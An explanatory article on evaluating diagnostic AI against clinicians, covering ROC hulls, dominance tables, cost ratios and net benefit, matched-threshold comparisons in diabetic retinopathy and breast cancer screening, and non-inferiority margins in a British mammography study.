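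This test rules out more points than Pareto dominance does. Suppose a second doctor has a false positive rate of 0.12 and a sensitivity of 0.85. This doctor finds more cases than the first doctor and raises fewer false alarms than the AI, so neither of them dominates the second doctor. Randomly sending 47% of patients to the AI and 53% to the first doctor would give the same false positive rate and a higher sensitivity of 0.87. Provost and Fawcett prove that this kind of random assignment can reach any point on the hull.

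The hull also shows whether a disagreement about costs changes which classifier is best. In one of their examples, healthy cases outnumber diseased ones five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and one classifier is best for that whole range. For slopes between 1/2 and 3, three classifiers are each best for part of the range.

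### Dominance tables with doctors in them

Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, turned the hull into a table, now known as a dominance table. Each corner of the hull is the cheapest choice for slopes between those of the two segments that meet there. For the invented AI and doctor, the table looks like this:

| Slope of equal-cost lines | Cheapest choice | Cost ratio at 10% prevalence | Cost ratio at 1% prevalence |
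|---|---|---|---|
| Above 16 | Refer nobody | Below 0.56 | Below 6.2 |
| 1 to 16 | Doctor | 0.56 to 9 | 6.2 to 99 |
| 0.0625 to 1 | AI | 9 to 144 | 99 to 1,584 |
| Below 0.0625 | Refer everyone | Above 144 | Above 1,584 |

The original method compared algorithms with each other. In *Human Versus Machine*, Merry, Riddle and Warren add doctors to the table, each as a single point. This avoids both averaging the doctors and fitting a curve to them. Their worked example has two models that detect retinopathy in smartphone photographs, and 15 specialists. Only three specialists are on the hull. The last column below applies the equal-cost formula to the 17.7% prevalence that they assume:

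| Slope | Cheapest choice | Sensitivity, specificity | Cost ratio at 17.7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Model A | 0.93, 0.60 or more lenient | Above 15 |
| 0.31 to 0.50 | Specialist A | 0.89, 0.73 | 9.3 to 15 |
| 0.50 to 1.14 | Specialist B | 0.83, 0.85 | 4.1 to 9.3 |
| 1.14 to 4.33 | Specialist C | 0.75, 0.92 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Above 4.33 | Model B | Stricter than Specialist C | Below 1.1 |

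A specialist is best at every ratio from about 1.1 to 15, and a model is best only at the extremes. Neither "the AI won" nor "the doctors won" would describe this result.

Merry and colleagues reach different conclusions from the same slopes because they invert the prevalence ratio. At 17.7% prevalence, there are 4.65 healthy people for every sick one. To find how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, they multiply each slope by 4.65, but the formula requires dividing by it. They conclude that Model A is best for screening if both errors are equally bad. The correct slope in that case is 4.65, which favours Model B.

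They then consider a second examination of the people Model A flagged, assuming that 41% of them have the disease and that a false alarm is now five times as bad as a miss. They conclude that specialists are still preferable, but the correct slope is 7.2, so Model B wins again. (With Model A's error rates, 33% of the flagged people would have the disease, not 41%, but Model B wins at either figure.) The second step also assumes that error rates stay the same among people a model has already flagged, which is unlikely because the healthy people in this group are the ones whose photographs looked suspicious. The table is still sound, and so is the idea of including doctors in it.

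A dominance table doesn't show how much better the winner is. Holte makes this criticism of ROC plots in general. He recommends cost curves, which he developed with Drummond, because they show when one classifier beats another and by how much. At a ratio of 12, Specialist A's net benefit is only about 2 true cases per 1,000 people higher than Model A's, so a hospital could reasonably choose the model because it is cheaper or more readily available.

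### Objections to the cost ratio

All these methods need a cost ratio, and critics can ask who is entitled to set it. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective and different from one clinician or patient to the next. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, however, argues that researchers can find it fairly easily by asking about common medical practice, and can plot a range of ratios rather than one.

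*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses the thresholds clinicians gave for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Advanced surgery is usually recommended above 10%, but clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that missing a malignant tumour is 19 times as bad as performing advanced surgery on a benign one, while a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as bad.

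A range that wide can still settle a comparison. If retinopathy specialists disagreed as much as these clinicians, all of them would prefer the AI to the Thai graders, because the break-even ratio for that comparison is 0.74. They would also all prefer the invented doctor to the invented AI at 1% prevalence, where the break-even ratio is 99. They would split only at 10% prevalence, where it is 9, so the choice there depends on the ratio used.

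The harm from a false alarm also depends on how busy the specialists are. The Thai AI would refer 157 of every 1,000 images and the graders 107, so the AI would send 46% more referrals to ophthalmologists, who were already scarce. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues note that programmes with fewer resources may need a higher threshold for referral. If the ministry could handle only 107 referrals per 1,000 images, it could raise the AI's threshold. On the equal-width curve with an AUC of 0.987, the AI would then find about 98 cases and raise 9 false alarms, compared with the graders' 90 and 18.

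Another objection is that one ratio can't fit every patient. Moderate retinopathy may need only regular monitoring, while the most advanced form, proliferative retinopathy, can need prompt treatment. The graders missed roughly 820 referable images, 73 of which showed severe or proliferative disease. The AI missed about 100, including 20 such images. For someone who gives moderate cases no weight, the AI finds 53 more serious cases but raises about 530 extra false alarms, or 10 per case. That person would need a ratio above about 10, rather than 0.74, to prefer the AI, although 10 is not high for a disease that can cause blindness.

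Researchers can calculate net benefit separately for groups with different ratios, and an AI that outputs probabilities can apply a different threshold to each patient. A fixed yes/no answer can't be adjusted this way, but a doctor who talks to the patient can consider their circumstances before answering. The doctors in Feng and colleagues' study may have been doing this if they hesitated to warn older couples.

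Uncertainty in the error rates carries over into the break-even ratio. If the invented comparison came from a study of 1,000 people, with 100 true cases, the AI's lead in cases found could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 instead of 15, which would put the break-even ratio anywhere from about 6 to 22. Merry and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle this kind of variation. The variation matters especially for a hull, which is built from the best results in a group, because some of those results will be lucky. If 15 equally good specialists each truly catch 83% of cases, and each judges a different set of 50 true cases, the highest measured sensitivity among them will be about 9 points too high on average.

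The Thai study was large enough to make chance a minor concern, but its reference standard was imperfect. Retinal specialists settled the cases where the AI and the grader disagreed about referral. Where the two agreed, the researchers generally accepted their answer, so a case that both missed would count as healthy. When the specialists checked a 5% sample of these agreements, they confirmed 96.2%. Applying that rate to all the unchecked images lowers the AI's sensitivity and specificity to 0.862 and 0.934, and the graders' to 0.611 and 0.959. These drops are large but similar for both sides, so the break-even ratio barely moves, from 0.74 to 0.72 at the same prevalence.

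### What the 2025 guidance recommends

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance to researchers who test medical prediction models. It assesses 32 measures by two criteria. The first is whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. The second is whether the measure either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the harm done by each kind of error. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

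They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. A calibration plot shows, for example, whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the disease. AUC doesn't measure this. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but doctors following the model would then decide against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

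Doctors who answer only yes or no give no predicted probabilities to plot, and their AUC depends on a fitted curve. Researchers can calculate only one of the four recommended items, net benefit, in the same way for doctors and AI systems.

The guidance also rejects some common shortcuts. One is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. The invented AI and doctor both have an index of 0.75, and they tie when p_t equals the prevalence, whether that is 10% or 1%. Another is to require a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for this in decision theory, because the same minimum can require very different thresholds depending on the specificity and the prevalence.

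### A trial with no human readers

US regulators nevertheless relied on minimum rates when they authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs. The system's threshold was fixed before the trial, and the company that made IDx-DR had no access to the system during it.

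The reference standard was much stronger than in the earlier studies. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic images and scans of retinal thickness, and expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test where experts graded only the photographs given to the AI.

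The trial's goals were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which the researchers had discussed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded both. However, the trial only had to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was 75% and specificity was 77.5%, and the data clearly rule those out. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial didn't show that the true sensitivity is above that goal.

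Fixed goals have advantages over a comparison with doctors. Researchers can't make the AI look better by recruiting weak readers or averaging strong ones, and everyone knows the standard before the results arrive. But minimum rates can also favour the worse system. The Thai graders' sensitivity of 0.734 would fall below the 75% floor, despite their specificity of 0.980. A system just above both floors would pass, yet if 19% of people had the disease, it would be better than the graders only if a missed case were worse than about 53 false alarms. (The two studies used different reference standards, so this is only an illustration.)

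No doctors read the images for comparison, so the trial can't show that IDx-DR performs at a human level. Abràmoff and colleagues still conclude that it can bring "specialty-level diagnostics" to primary care. In support, they cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved other patients, and Abràmoff and colleagues don't give the ophthalmologists' specificities, so the ophthalmologists could have been less accurate than IDx-DR or just more reluctant to flag disease.

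Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* to test another system, AEYE-DS, against expert graders at a reading centre in three trials with more than 1,200 patients. IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed its system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

For many patients in those clinics, the realistic alternative may be no examination, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. Among trial participants not recruited for high blood sugar, 19% had more than mild retinopathy. Per 1,000 such people, IDx-DR would find 169 cases and raise 75 false alarms. Compared with no examination, it does more good than harm if a missed case is more than about half as bad as a false alarm. This standard is much easier to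 meet than matching an ophthalmologist, but it may be the relevant one for patients who would otherwise not see one.

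## Breast screening: setting the AI to the readers' sensitivity or specificity

The IDx-DR trial had no human readers to compare with the AI, but breast screening programmes record what radiologists decided about every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and cancer registries record which women turned out to have cancer. In Denmark, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if they disagree, a third, the arbitrator, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Researchers can run an AI on the old images and compare its answers with the radiologists'. They often use a matched comparison, setting the AI's threshold so that its rate of one kind of error equals the readers' and then comparing the rates of the other kind.

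### How a matched comparison works

Suppose the readers in a programme caught 640 of 1,000 cancers and recalled 2% of healthy women. To match on sensitivity, a researcher sets the AI's threshold at the 640th highest score among the 1,000 cancers, so that the AI also catches 640. The researcher then finds what percentage of healthy women score at or above that threshold. The AI is worse than the readers if the result is 3% and better if it is 1%. To match on specificity, the researcher sets the threshold so that the AI recalls 2% of healthy women, then counts the cancers it catches.

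On an ROC plot, matching on sensitivity means moving horizontally from the readers' point to the AI's curve, and matching on specificity means moving vertically. Because the curve rises from left to right, both comparisons give the same winner, but the size of the gap can be very different.

Matching the AI's sensitivity or specificity to the readers' requires knowing who has cancer. A clinic doesn't know this about its next patients, so it has to use a threshold set earlier on other women's mammograms. If researchers set the threshold on the same images they use for the test, the AI and the readers are guaranteed to tie on the matched measure, and the threshold depends partly on chance in that sample. An AI set to catch 64 of 100 cancers in one sample could easily catch 57 or 71 of the next 100.

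Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, fixed the AI's threshold before testing it. Using German mammograms from one group of women, they set it so that the AI caught 86% of the cancers that screening had found, the same share as an individual radiologist. They then tested it on other women. At the same six screening sites, the AI caught 84.2% of cancers with a specificity of 89.5%, compared with 85.7% and 93.4% for the radiologists. At two new sites, the AI caught 84.6% with a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4%. The AI did worse on both measures, even though the threshold was chosen to match the radiologists' sensitivity. If the researchers had matched sensitivity on the test images instead, they would have hidden the drop in the AI's sensitivity.

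A threshold set to match the readers can also stop matching them later. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports that a software upgrade to the mammography equipment tripled one AI's recall rate.

### Two headlines from one Danish region

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system called Transpara on 257,671 mammograms, about 95% of the screening mammograms taken in the Region of Southern Denmark between August 2014 and August 2018. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors confirmed it after the screening or within the next 24 months. Screening had found 1,479 of the 2,041 cancers, and the other 562 were interval cancers, which came to light between screenings.

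Transpara gives each examination a score from 0 to 10 and has no built-in threshold for working alone. The researchers therefore chose two thresholds to match the first readers, the radiologists who read each mammogram first. A threshold of 9.57 matched their sensitivity and one of 9.71 matched their specificity. The recall figures in this table are approximate:

| | Cancers found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recalls |
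|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readers | 1,301 | 63.7% | 97.8% | 6,970 |
| AI matched on sensitivity | 1,301 | 63.7% | 96.5% | 10,340 |
| AI matched on specificity | 1,197 | 58.6% | 97.8% | 6,880 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the AI finds as many breast cancers as a radiologist, or that it raises no more false alarms than a radiologist. Each report would use the measure on which the researchers had set the AI to match the radiologists. The rows together show that the first readers were better, because they did at least as well as Transpara on both kinds of error at every threshold from 9.57 to 9.71.

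Because more than 99% of the mammograms were from women without cancer, the loss of 1.3 percentage points in specificity means 3,369 more recalls, an increase of 48%, with no additional cancers found. The loss of 5.1 points in sensitivity means 104 more missed cancers, an increase of 14% over the 740 that the first readers missed.

Elhakim and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test the AI. With 2,041 cancers, chance alone would shift the matched sensitivity by only a percentage point or two. A bigger concern is that the thresholds may not work elsewhere, since all the images came from one manufacturer's machines and the thresholds reflect how readily Danish radiologists recall women.

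### The same women, a different product

Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They studied the same region over the same four years, using the same cancer definition and matching method. After exclusions, they had 249,402 mammograms and 2,033 cancers. The first readers' sensitivity of 63.5% and specificity of 97.7% were almost identical to those in the other study. The main difference was that Kühl and colleagues tested a different product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which scores images from 0 to 100.

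Set to the first readers' specificity, Lunit's system caught 62.6% of the cancers, 18 fewer than the first readers. The difference was not statistically significant, and Kühl and colleagues describe the AI's accuracy as equivalent. The AI and the first readers disagreed on 23% of the cancers, which implies that the AI's true sensitivity was between 3 points lower and 1 point higher than theirs. Whether a 3-point deficit counts as equivalent depends on a non-inferiority margin, which the researchers hadn't set.

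When matched to the first readers' sensitivity, the same system had a specificity of 97.5%, significantly lower than their 97.7%. It would have recalled roughly 480 more women, an increase of about 7%. So the AI performs about as well as the first readers when the researchers match on specificity and worse when they match on sensitivity, although the AI's curve and the readers' point are the same. The study could detect a much smaller difference in specificity than in sensitivity because it included about 247,000 mammograms without cancer and only 2,033 with it.

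The result also depends on which radiologists the AI has to match. Radiologists with less than five years of experience did more than half of the first readings, while those with at least ten years did 68% of the second readings. The second readers had a sensitivity of 67.8% and a specificity of 98.0%, both higher than the AI's at either threshold. The full process of two readers and an arbitrator had a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 97.8%.

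### Choosing thresholds in one country and testing in another

McKinney and colleagues at Google (2020) chose their thresholds before the test. According to Kühl and colleagues, the Google team used British training data to set a different threshold for each group of readers it planned to compare the AI with, looking for thresholds at which the AI would beat the average reader or be no worse. The team then applied the British thresholds to a separate set of American mammograms. Google DeepMind (2020) announced that the system identified women with cancer more accurately than individual specialists and with lower false positive rates.

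McKinney and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate data, so they couldn't have tuned them to the test results. But because each group of readers had its own threshold, a hospital that runs the AI at a single threshold can't count on getting all the reported results. Applying British thresholds to American data tests whether the AI's scores mean the same thing in both countries. It also carries over a British judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable, which American radiologists and patients may not share.

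Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020), in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment*, compared three products on mammograms from 739 Swedish women with breast cancer and 8,066 healthy women. They set each product to the first readers' specificity of 96.6%. At that setting, the best algorithm caught 81.9% of the cancers, compared with 77.4% for first readers and 80.1% for second readers, according to The Hospitalist. The algorithm did not have the earlier mammograms or symptom information that the radiologists had.

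That result describes the best of three products. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, uses the product with the middle AUC instead, because picking the best performer after seeing the results biases the estimate upwards. The middle product caught only 67.0% of the cancers. A Norwegian study of a sample with 1,254 cancers, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, also matched its AI to the first readers' specificity:

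| | Specificity of both | AI's sensitivity | First readers' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Transpara | 97.8% | 58.6% | 63.7% |
| Denmark, Lunit | 97.7% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| Norway | 97.6% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Sweden, middle product | 96.6% | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Sweden, best product | 96.6% | 81.9% | 77.4% |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the studies had different mixes of cancers. For example, Salim and colleagues counted interval cancers for 12 months after screening and the Danish researchers counted them for 24, which probably explains some of the difference between their first readers. Within rows, the AI ranges from 10 points behind the first readers to 4.5 points ahead, so anyone making a claim about AI in breast screening needs to name the product.

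### Matching to 552 readers in a test

Everyone who reads mammograms for Britain's National Health Service has to take a regular test called PERFORMS, in which they judge 60 examinations with known results. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham gave two of these tests to Lunit's system, in the same version as in the Danish study. They compared it with 552 readers who had taken the tests between 2018 and 2021. The tests included 70 breasts with cancer and 170 without. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports the results at two kinds of threshold:

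| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the readers | 90% | 76% |
| AI at the developer's suggested threshold | 84% | 89% |
| AI at thresholds matched to the readers | 91% | 77% |

At the matched thresholds, the AI and the readers appear to perform about equally well. At the developer's threshold, the AI would miss about 4 more of the 70 cancers than the average reader but raise about 22 fewer false alarms. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant. With just 70 cancers, the AI's true sensitivity at that threshold could be anywhere from about 75% to 93%, and the researchers said the tests were too small to show equivalence there. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) nevertheless summarises the study as finding "no difference in performance".

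The developer's threshold is more informative for a hospital that plans to install the product as delivered. The matched thresholds show only that the AI could match the average reader's balance of errors on this test. They were also very low. One was 2.91 on the product's scale of 0 to 100, and the AI detected one woman's cancer at that threshold but missed it at 3.06.

Other researchers used very different thresholds for the same product. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (Kwon, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 10 for Korean screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish reader study, used a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had matched to the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening.

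| Setting | How the threshold was chosen | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| British PERFORMS test | Matched to the readers on the test images | About 3 |
| Korean screening | Fixed cut-off | 10 |
| Swedish reader study | Matched in advance to radiologists in ordinary screening | 40 |
| Danish screening | Matched to first readers on the study's own images | About 80 |

Some of this variation may come from different software versions or equipment, since the Swedish images came from Hologic machines and the Danish ones from Siemens. But it also depends on how readily the readers flagged mammograms. In the PERFORMS tests, 29% of the breasts had cancer and the readers wrongly flagged 24% of the rest. In Danish screening, fewer than 1% of the mammograms were from women with cancer, and the first readers wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. Matching gives the AI the readers' level of caution in that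 setting, so a threshold matched in a test can be far too low for a clinic.

### How nine studies chose their thresholds

The 2026 meta-analysis combines nine studies that reported an AI's sensitivity and specificity in breast screening. The researchers grouped the studies' rules for choosing a threshold into three types:

| Rule | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a human reader's specificity | 3 | 58.9% to 67.0% | 96.6% to 97.9% |
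| Maximise the Youden index on the test data | 2 | 72.4% to 72.8% | 88.3% to 92.9% |
| Use the vendor's or the model's own cut-off | 4 | 67.0% to 93.0% | 76.3% to 93.0% |

The studies that set the AI to match human readers have the lowest sensitivities and the highest specificities, because radiologists in these programmes recall few women and an AI matched to them also has to be strict. The low sensitivities don't mean that these products were worse at finding cancer.

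The two studies that maximised the Youden index chose the best threshold using the test images. That threshold was probably best partly by luck, so the AI would probably do slightly worse on new images. This problem is smaller when researchers match the readers' sensitivity or specificity on the test data, because they aren't looking for the highest score. One of the two studies had only 211 mammograms, so luck could have had a large effect.

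Using a vendor's cut-off avoids tuning the threshold to the test data, but a vendor may supply more than one. Mia, the system in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, comes with six preset operating points. Some favour sensitivity and others specificity, so a screening programme still has to choose among them.

Across the nine studies, sensitivity and specificity had a correlation of −0.75 on a scale that stretches out percentages near 0% and 100%. If all nine systems had the same ROC curve and differed only in their thresholds, the correlation would be close to −1, because lower thresholds raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. If the thresholds were equally strict and the systems differed only in quality, the correlation would be positive, because better systems would do better on both measures. The correlation of −0.75 therefore suggests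 that much of the variation comes from the choice of threshold, although nine studies give only a rough estimate.

The pooled sensitivity was 73.3% and the pooled specificity was 92.4%, which the meta-analysis calls "the average of nine different questions". No study necessarily used that operating point, and its false positive rate of 7.6% is more than three times that of the Danish first readers. To avoid counting the same women twice, the meta-analysis included the Danish study of Lunit's system but not the one of Transpara, which had a weaker result.

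### What matching assumes

When researchers match an AI to the readers' sensitivity or specificity, they treat the readers' own operating point as the right place for a comparison, but readers in different countries flag very different shares of examinations. Korean radiologists in Kwon's study flagged 22.5%, compared with 2.7% for the Danish first readers. An AI matched to either group could be called human-level, although one would recall about eight times as many women as the other.

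Patients might prefer a different threshold altogether. Lowering Transpara's threshold from 9.71 to 9.57 added about 32 false alarms for each extra cancer detected, far fewer than the 500 that women would accept in the survey cited by Mallett and colleagues. By those women's standards, the Danish first readers also recall too few women, and a comparison at a lower threshold would be more useful, but there are no reader results there. A programme that is short of radiologists may still be unable to handle the extra recalls. Calculating net benefit would at least make explicit how missed cancers are weighted against false alarms.

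Matching also counts all cancers equally. When Transpara and the first readers each caught 1,301 cancers, Transpara caught 100 more interval cancers and 100 fewer of the cancers that screening had found. Lunit's system, matched on sensitivity, found 213 of the 377 invasive tumours measuring 21 to 50 millimetres, while the first readers found 174. But it found 350 of the 568 tumours no larger than 10 millimetres, while they found 394. Equal sensitivity could therefore mean different outcomes for patients, since the purpose of screening is to find cancers early.

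Some of these differences come from how the studies define a true case, which favours the radiologists. Screening finds a cancer only if radiologists recall the woman, so every screen-detected cancer is one that the radiologists' process caught. If the AI alone flags a woman, nobody examines her further, and she counts as a false alarm unless a cancer appears within two years. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI matched on specificity moved ahead of the first readers, catching 35.1% of cancers to their 31.5%, with specificities of 97.8% and 97.7%.

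But that count may favour the AI, because some of those cancers may not have existed at the time of the original mammogram. The AI can also get credit for flagging the right woman because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the image. Elhakim and colleagues cite a study of an older version of Transpara in which the AI marked the correct location in only 58% of the potentially visible interval cancers it flagged. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) address this second problem in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* by scoring the location of each mark, for both the AI and 1,258 human readers.

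An AI that does worse than radiologists in a matched comparison can still be useful alongside them if it finds different cancers. Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first reader with Transpara while keeping the second reader and the arbitrator. At the threshold matched on specificity, the AI alone had missed 104 more cancers than the first readers, but the whole process found 1,522 cancers, compared with 1,509 for the original process. The recall rate stayed at 2.7%, but the arbitrator had 2,841 more disagreements to settle, an increase of 38%. At the threshold matched on sensitivity, the process found 1,555 cancers, but recalls rose by 25% and arbitrations by 78%.

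How much a radiologist and an AI gain from working together depends on how often they make the same mistakes. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* shows that when either can trigger a recall, the combination does better if their scores are less correlated for women with cancer and more correlated for healthy women. In that case they find different cancers but tend to raise the same false alarms. Comparing the AI with readers at matched sensitivity or specificity does not measure either correlation.

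In the Danish simulation, the AI sometimes disagreed with the second reader about a woman whose mammogram had never gone to arbitration. The researchers then simulated a decision with the arbitrators' usual accuracy. Real arbitrators might trust an AI more or less than a colleague, and researchers can find out only by using the AI in actual screening, as a Swedish randomised trial did.

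## Google's AI in British breast screening: the 5% margin and the reset threshold

Kühl and colleagues called their AI's accuracy equivalent to the first readers' without having said how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), a team from Google, Imperial College London and several hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), set such a limit in advance for *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran a newer version of the system Google had tested in 2020 on mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women at five screening services. They compared its answers with those of each mammogram's original first reader.

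A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the screening. Britain invites women for screening every three years, so this period includes the next visit. Of the 2,001 cancers, 876 were found at the original screening, 336 between screenings, and 789 at the next visit. The last two groups make up more than half of the cancers, so sensitivity is low for both humans and AI.

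| | AI | First readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 65 | 55 |

The AI found more cancers than the human readers but raised more false alarms, so neither was better on both measures. Kelly and colleagues report "superior" sensitivity and "noninferior" specificity. In Google's summary, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the AI had higher sensitivity "without compromising specificity". Its specificity was lower, however, and whether the difference matters depends on what "noninferior" means.

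### How a non-inferiority test works

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two methods are equal and measures the evidence against it. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the methods are equal. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least a stated margin. In practice, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the methods. The new method passes if, even at the worst end of the interval, it is worse by less than the margin.

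Kelly and colleagues set the margin at 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Here are four of their results, all measured against the first readers:

| | AI minus first readers, in points | 95% interval | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, all women | −0.9 | about −1.2 to −0.6 | Yes |
| Sensitivity, lower-risk cancers | +5.2 | −2.1 to +12.5 | Yes |
| Sensitivity, women from the most deprived tenth of areas | +7.0 | −10.3 to +24.4 | Not shown |
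| Sensitivity, women of mixed ethnicity | −4.8 | −16.0 to 0.0 | Not shown |

(The interval in the first row is an estimate worked back from the published P value.)

The AI's specificity is non-inferior but significantly worse, because the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and 0 percentage points. With about 114,000 healthy women, the study could detect a loss of less than one point, while the non-inferiority test only requires the loss to be smaller than five. The AI failed the non-inferiority test for women from the most deprived areas, even though it found more of their cancers than the first readers, because there were too few cancers to rule out a large deficit. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing a subgroup properly would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers.

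### What a 5-point margin allows

About 17 of every 1,000 women in the study had cancer. Losing 5 points of sensitivity would mean missing about 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women, while losing 5 points of specificity would mean about 49 more false alarms. If both losses are only just acceptable, a missed cancer is as bad as 57 false alarms.

That ratio is the number of healthy women for each woman with cancer, so it changes with the definition of a case. If Kelly and colleagues had counted only the 876 cancers that the original screening found, 5 points of sensitivity would have equalled 0.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and the same margins would have implied a ratio of about 131. Equal margins therefore weight missed cancers against false positives in a way that depends on how long the researchers follow the women.

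A ratio of 57 isn't unreasonable, and the women in the survey cited by Mallett and colleagues would have accepted a much higher one. A bigger problem is that a system can pass both tests while being worse on both kinds of error. In a study this size, an AI could have passed with measured specificity about 4.7 points below the first readers' and measured sensitivity about 2.5 points below. It would have raised about 93 false alarms per 1,000 women, compared with the first readers' 47, and found slightly fewer cancers. Such a system would correctly be called "non-inferior" in the statistical sense, though nobody should prefer it on accuracy, whatever their values.

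Kelly and colleagues say that the group managing the trial agreed on the margin before the study began, and that it is strict compared with those used in earlier breast screening research. The study's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), lists sensitivity and specificity as the main outcomes but doesn't give a margin.

A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), used the same margin but suggests that future studies consider separate margins for sensitivity and specificity. It reasons that there are so many healthy women that a study could test for a much smaller loss of specificity. The relative harm of the two errors is another reason. A screening programme that would accept losing 5 points of sensitivity, and thinks a missed cancer is as bad as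 10 false alarms, should accept losing only about 0.9 points of specificity.

Google's AI would have failed that stricter test, because the interval for its loss of specificity extends to about 1.2 points. But it would have been the better choice at a ratio of 10, because it found more cancers. Testing each rate against its own margin doesn't let a gain in one rate offset a loss in the other.

### Nine more false alarms for two more cancers

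The AI's sensitivity was 10.4 percentage points higher than the first readers', which means about 1.8 more cancers found per 1,000 women. Its specificity was 0.9 points lower, which means about 9 more false alarms per 1,000. This is consistent with the recall figures, in which the AI recalled about 10 more women per 1,000, just under 2 of whom had cancer.

The AI therefore raised about 5 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it detected, and it has the higher net benefit if missing a cancer is worse than raising 5 false alarms. Almost anyone would accept that it is worse, so these results support a stronger claim than "non-inferior specificity" suggests.

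Some of the extra cancers may not be real gains, because Google's AI, like Transpara, sometimes flagged the right woman but marked the wrong spot. It flagged about a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next visit. At the two services where experts had marked each cancer's position, the AI pointed to the right spot in only 58% of the flagged cancers that appeared between screenings and 53% of those found at the next visit.

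The study didn't have the first readers' marks. If those readers were always right about the location, and those percentages applied at all five services, the AI's lead would fall from 208 cancers to about 80, and it would raise about 14 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found. This estimate is pessimistic for the AI, because some of the first readers' recalls were probably for the wrong spot too.

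The balance between extra cancers and extra false alarms was very different for women attending their first screening. The figures for later screenings in this table follow from the published totals:

| Per 1,000 women | AI | First readers |
|---|---|---|
| First screening: recalled | 71 | 118 |
| First screening: cancers found | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Later screenings: recalled | 64 | 45 |
| Later screenings: cancers found | 9.2 | 7.3 |

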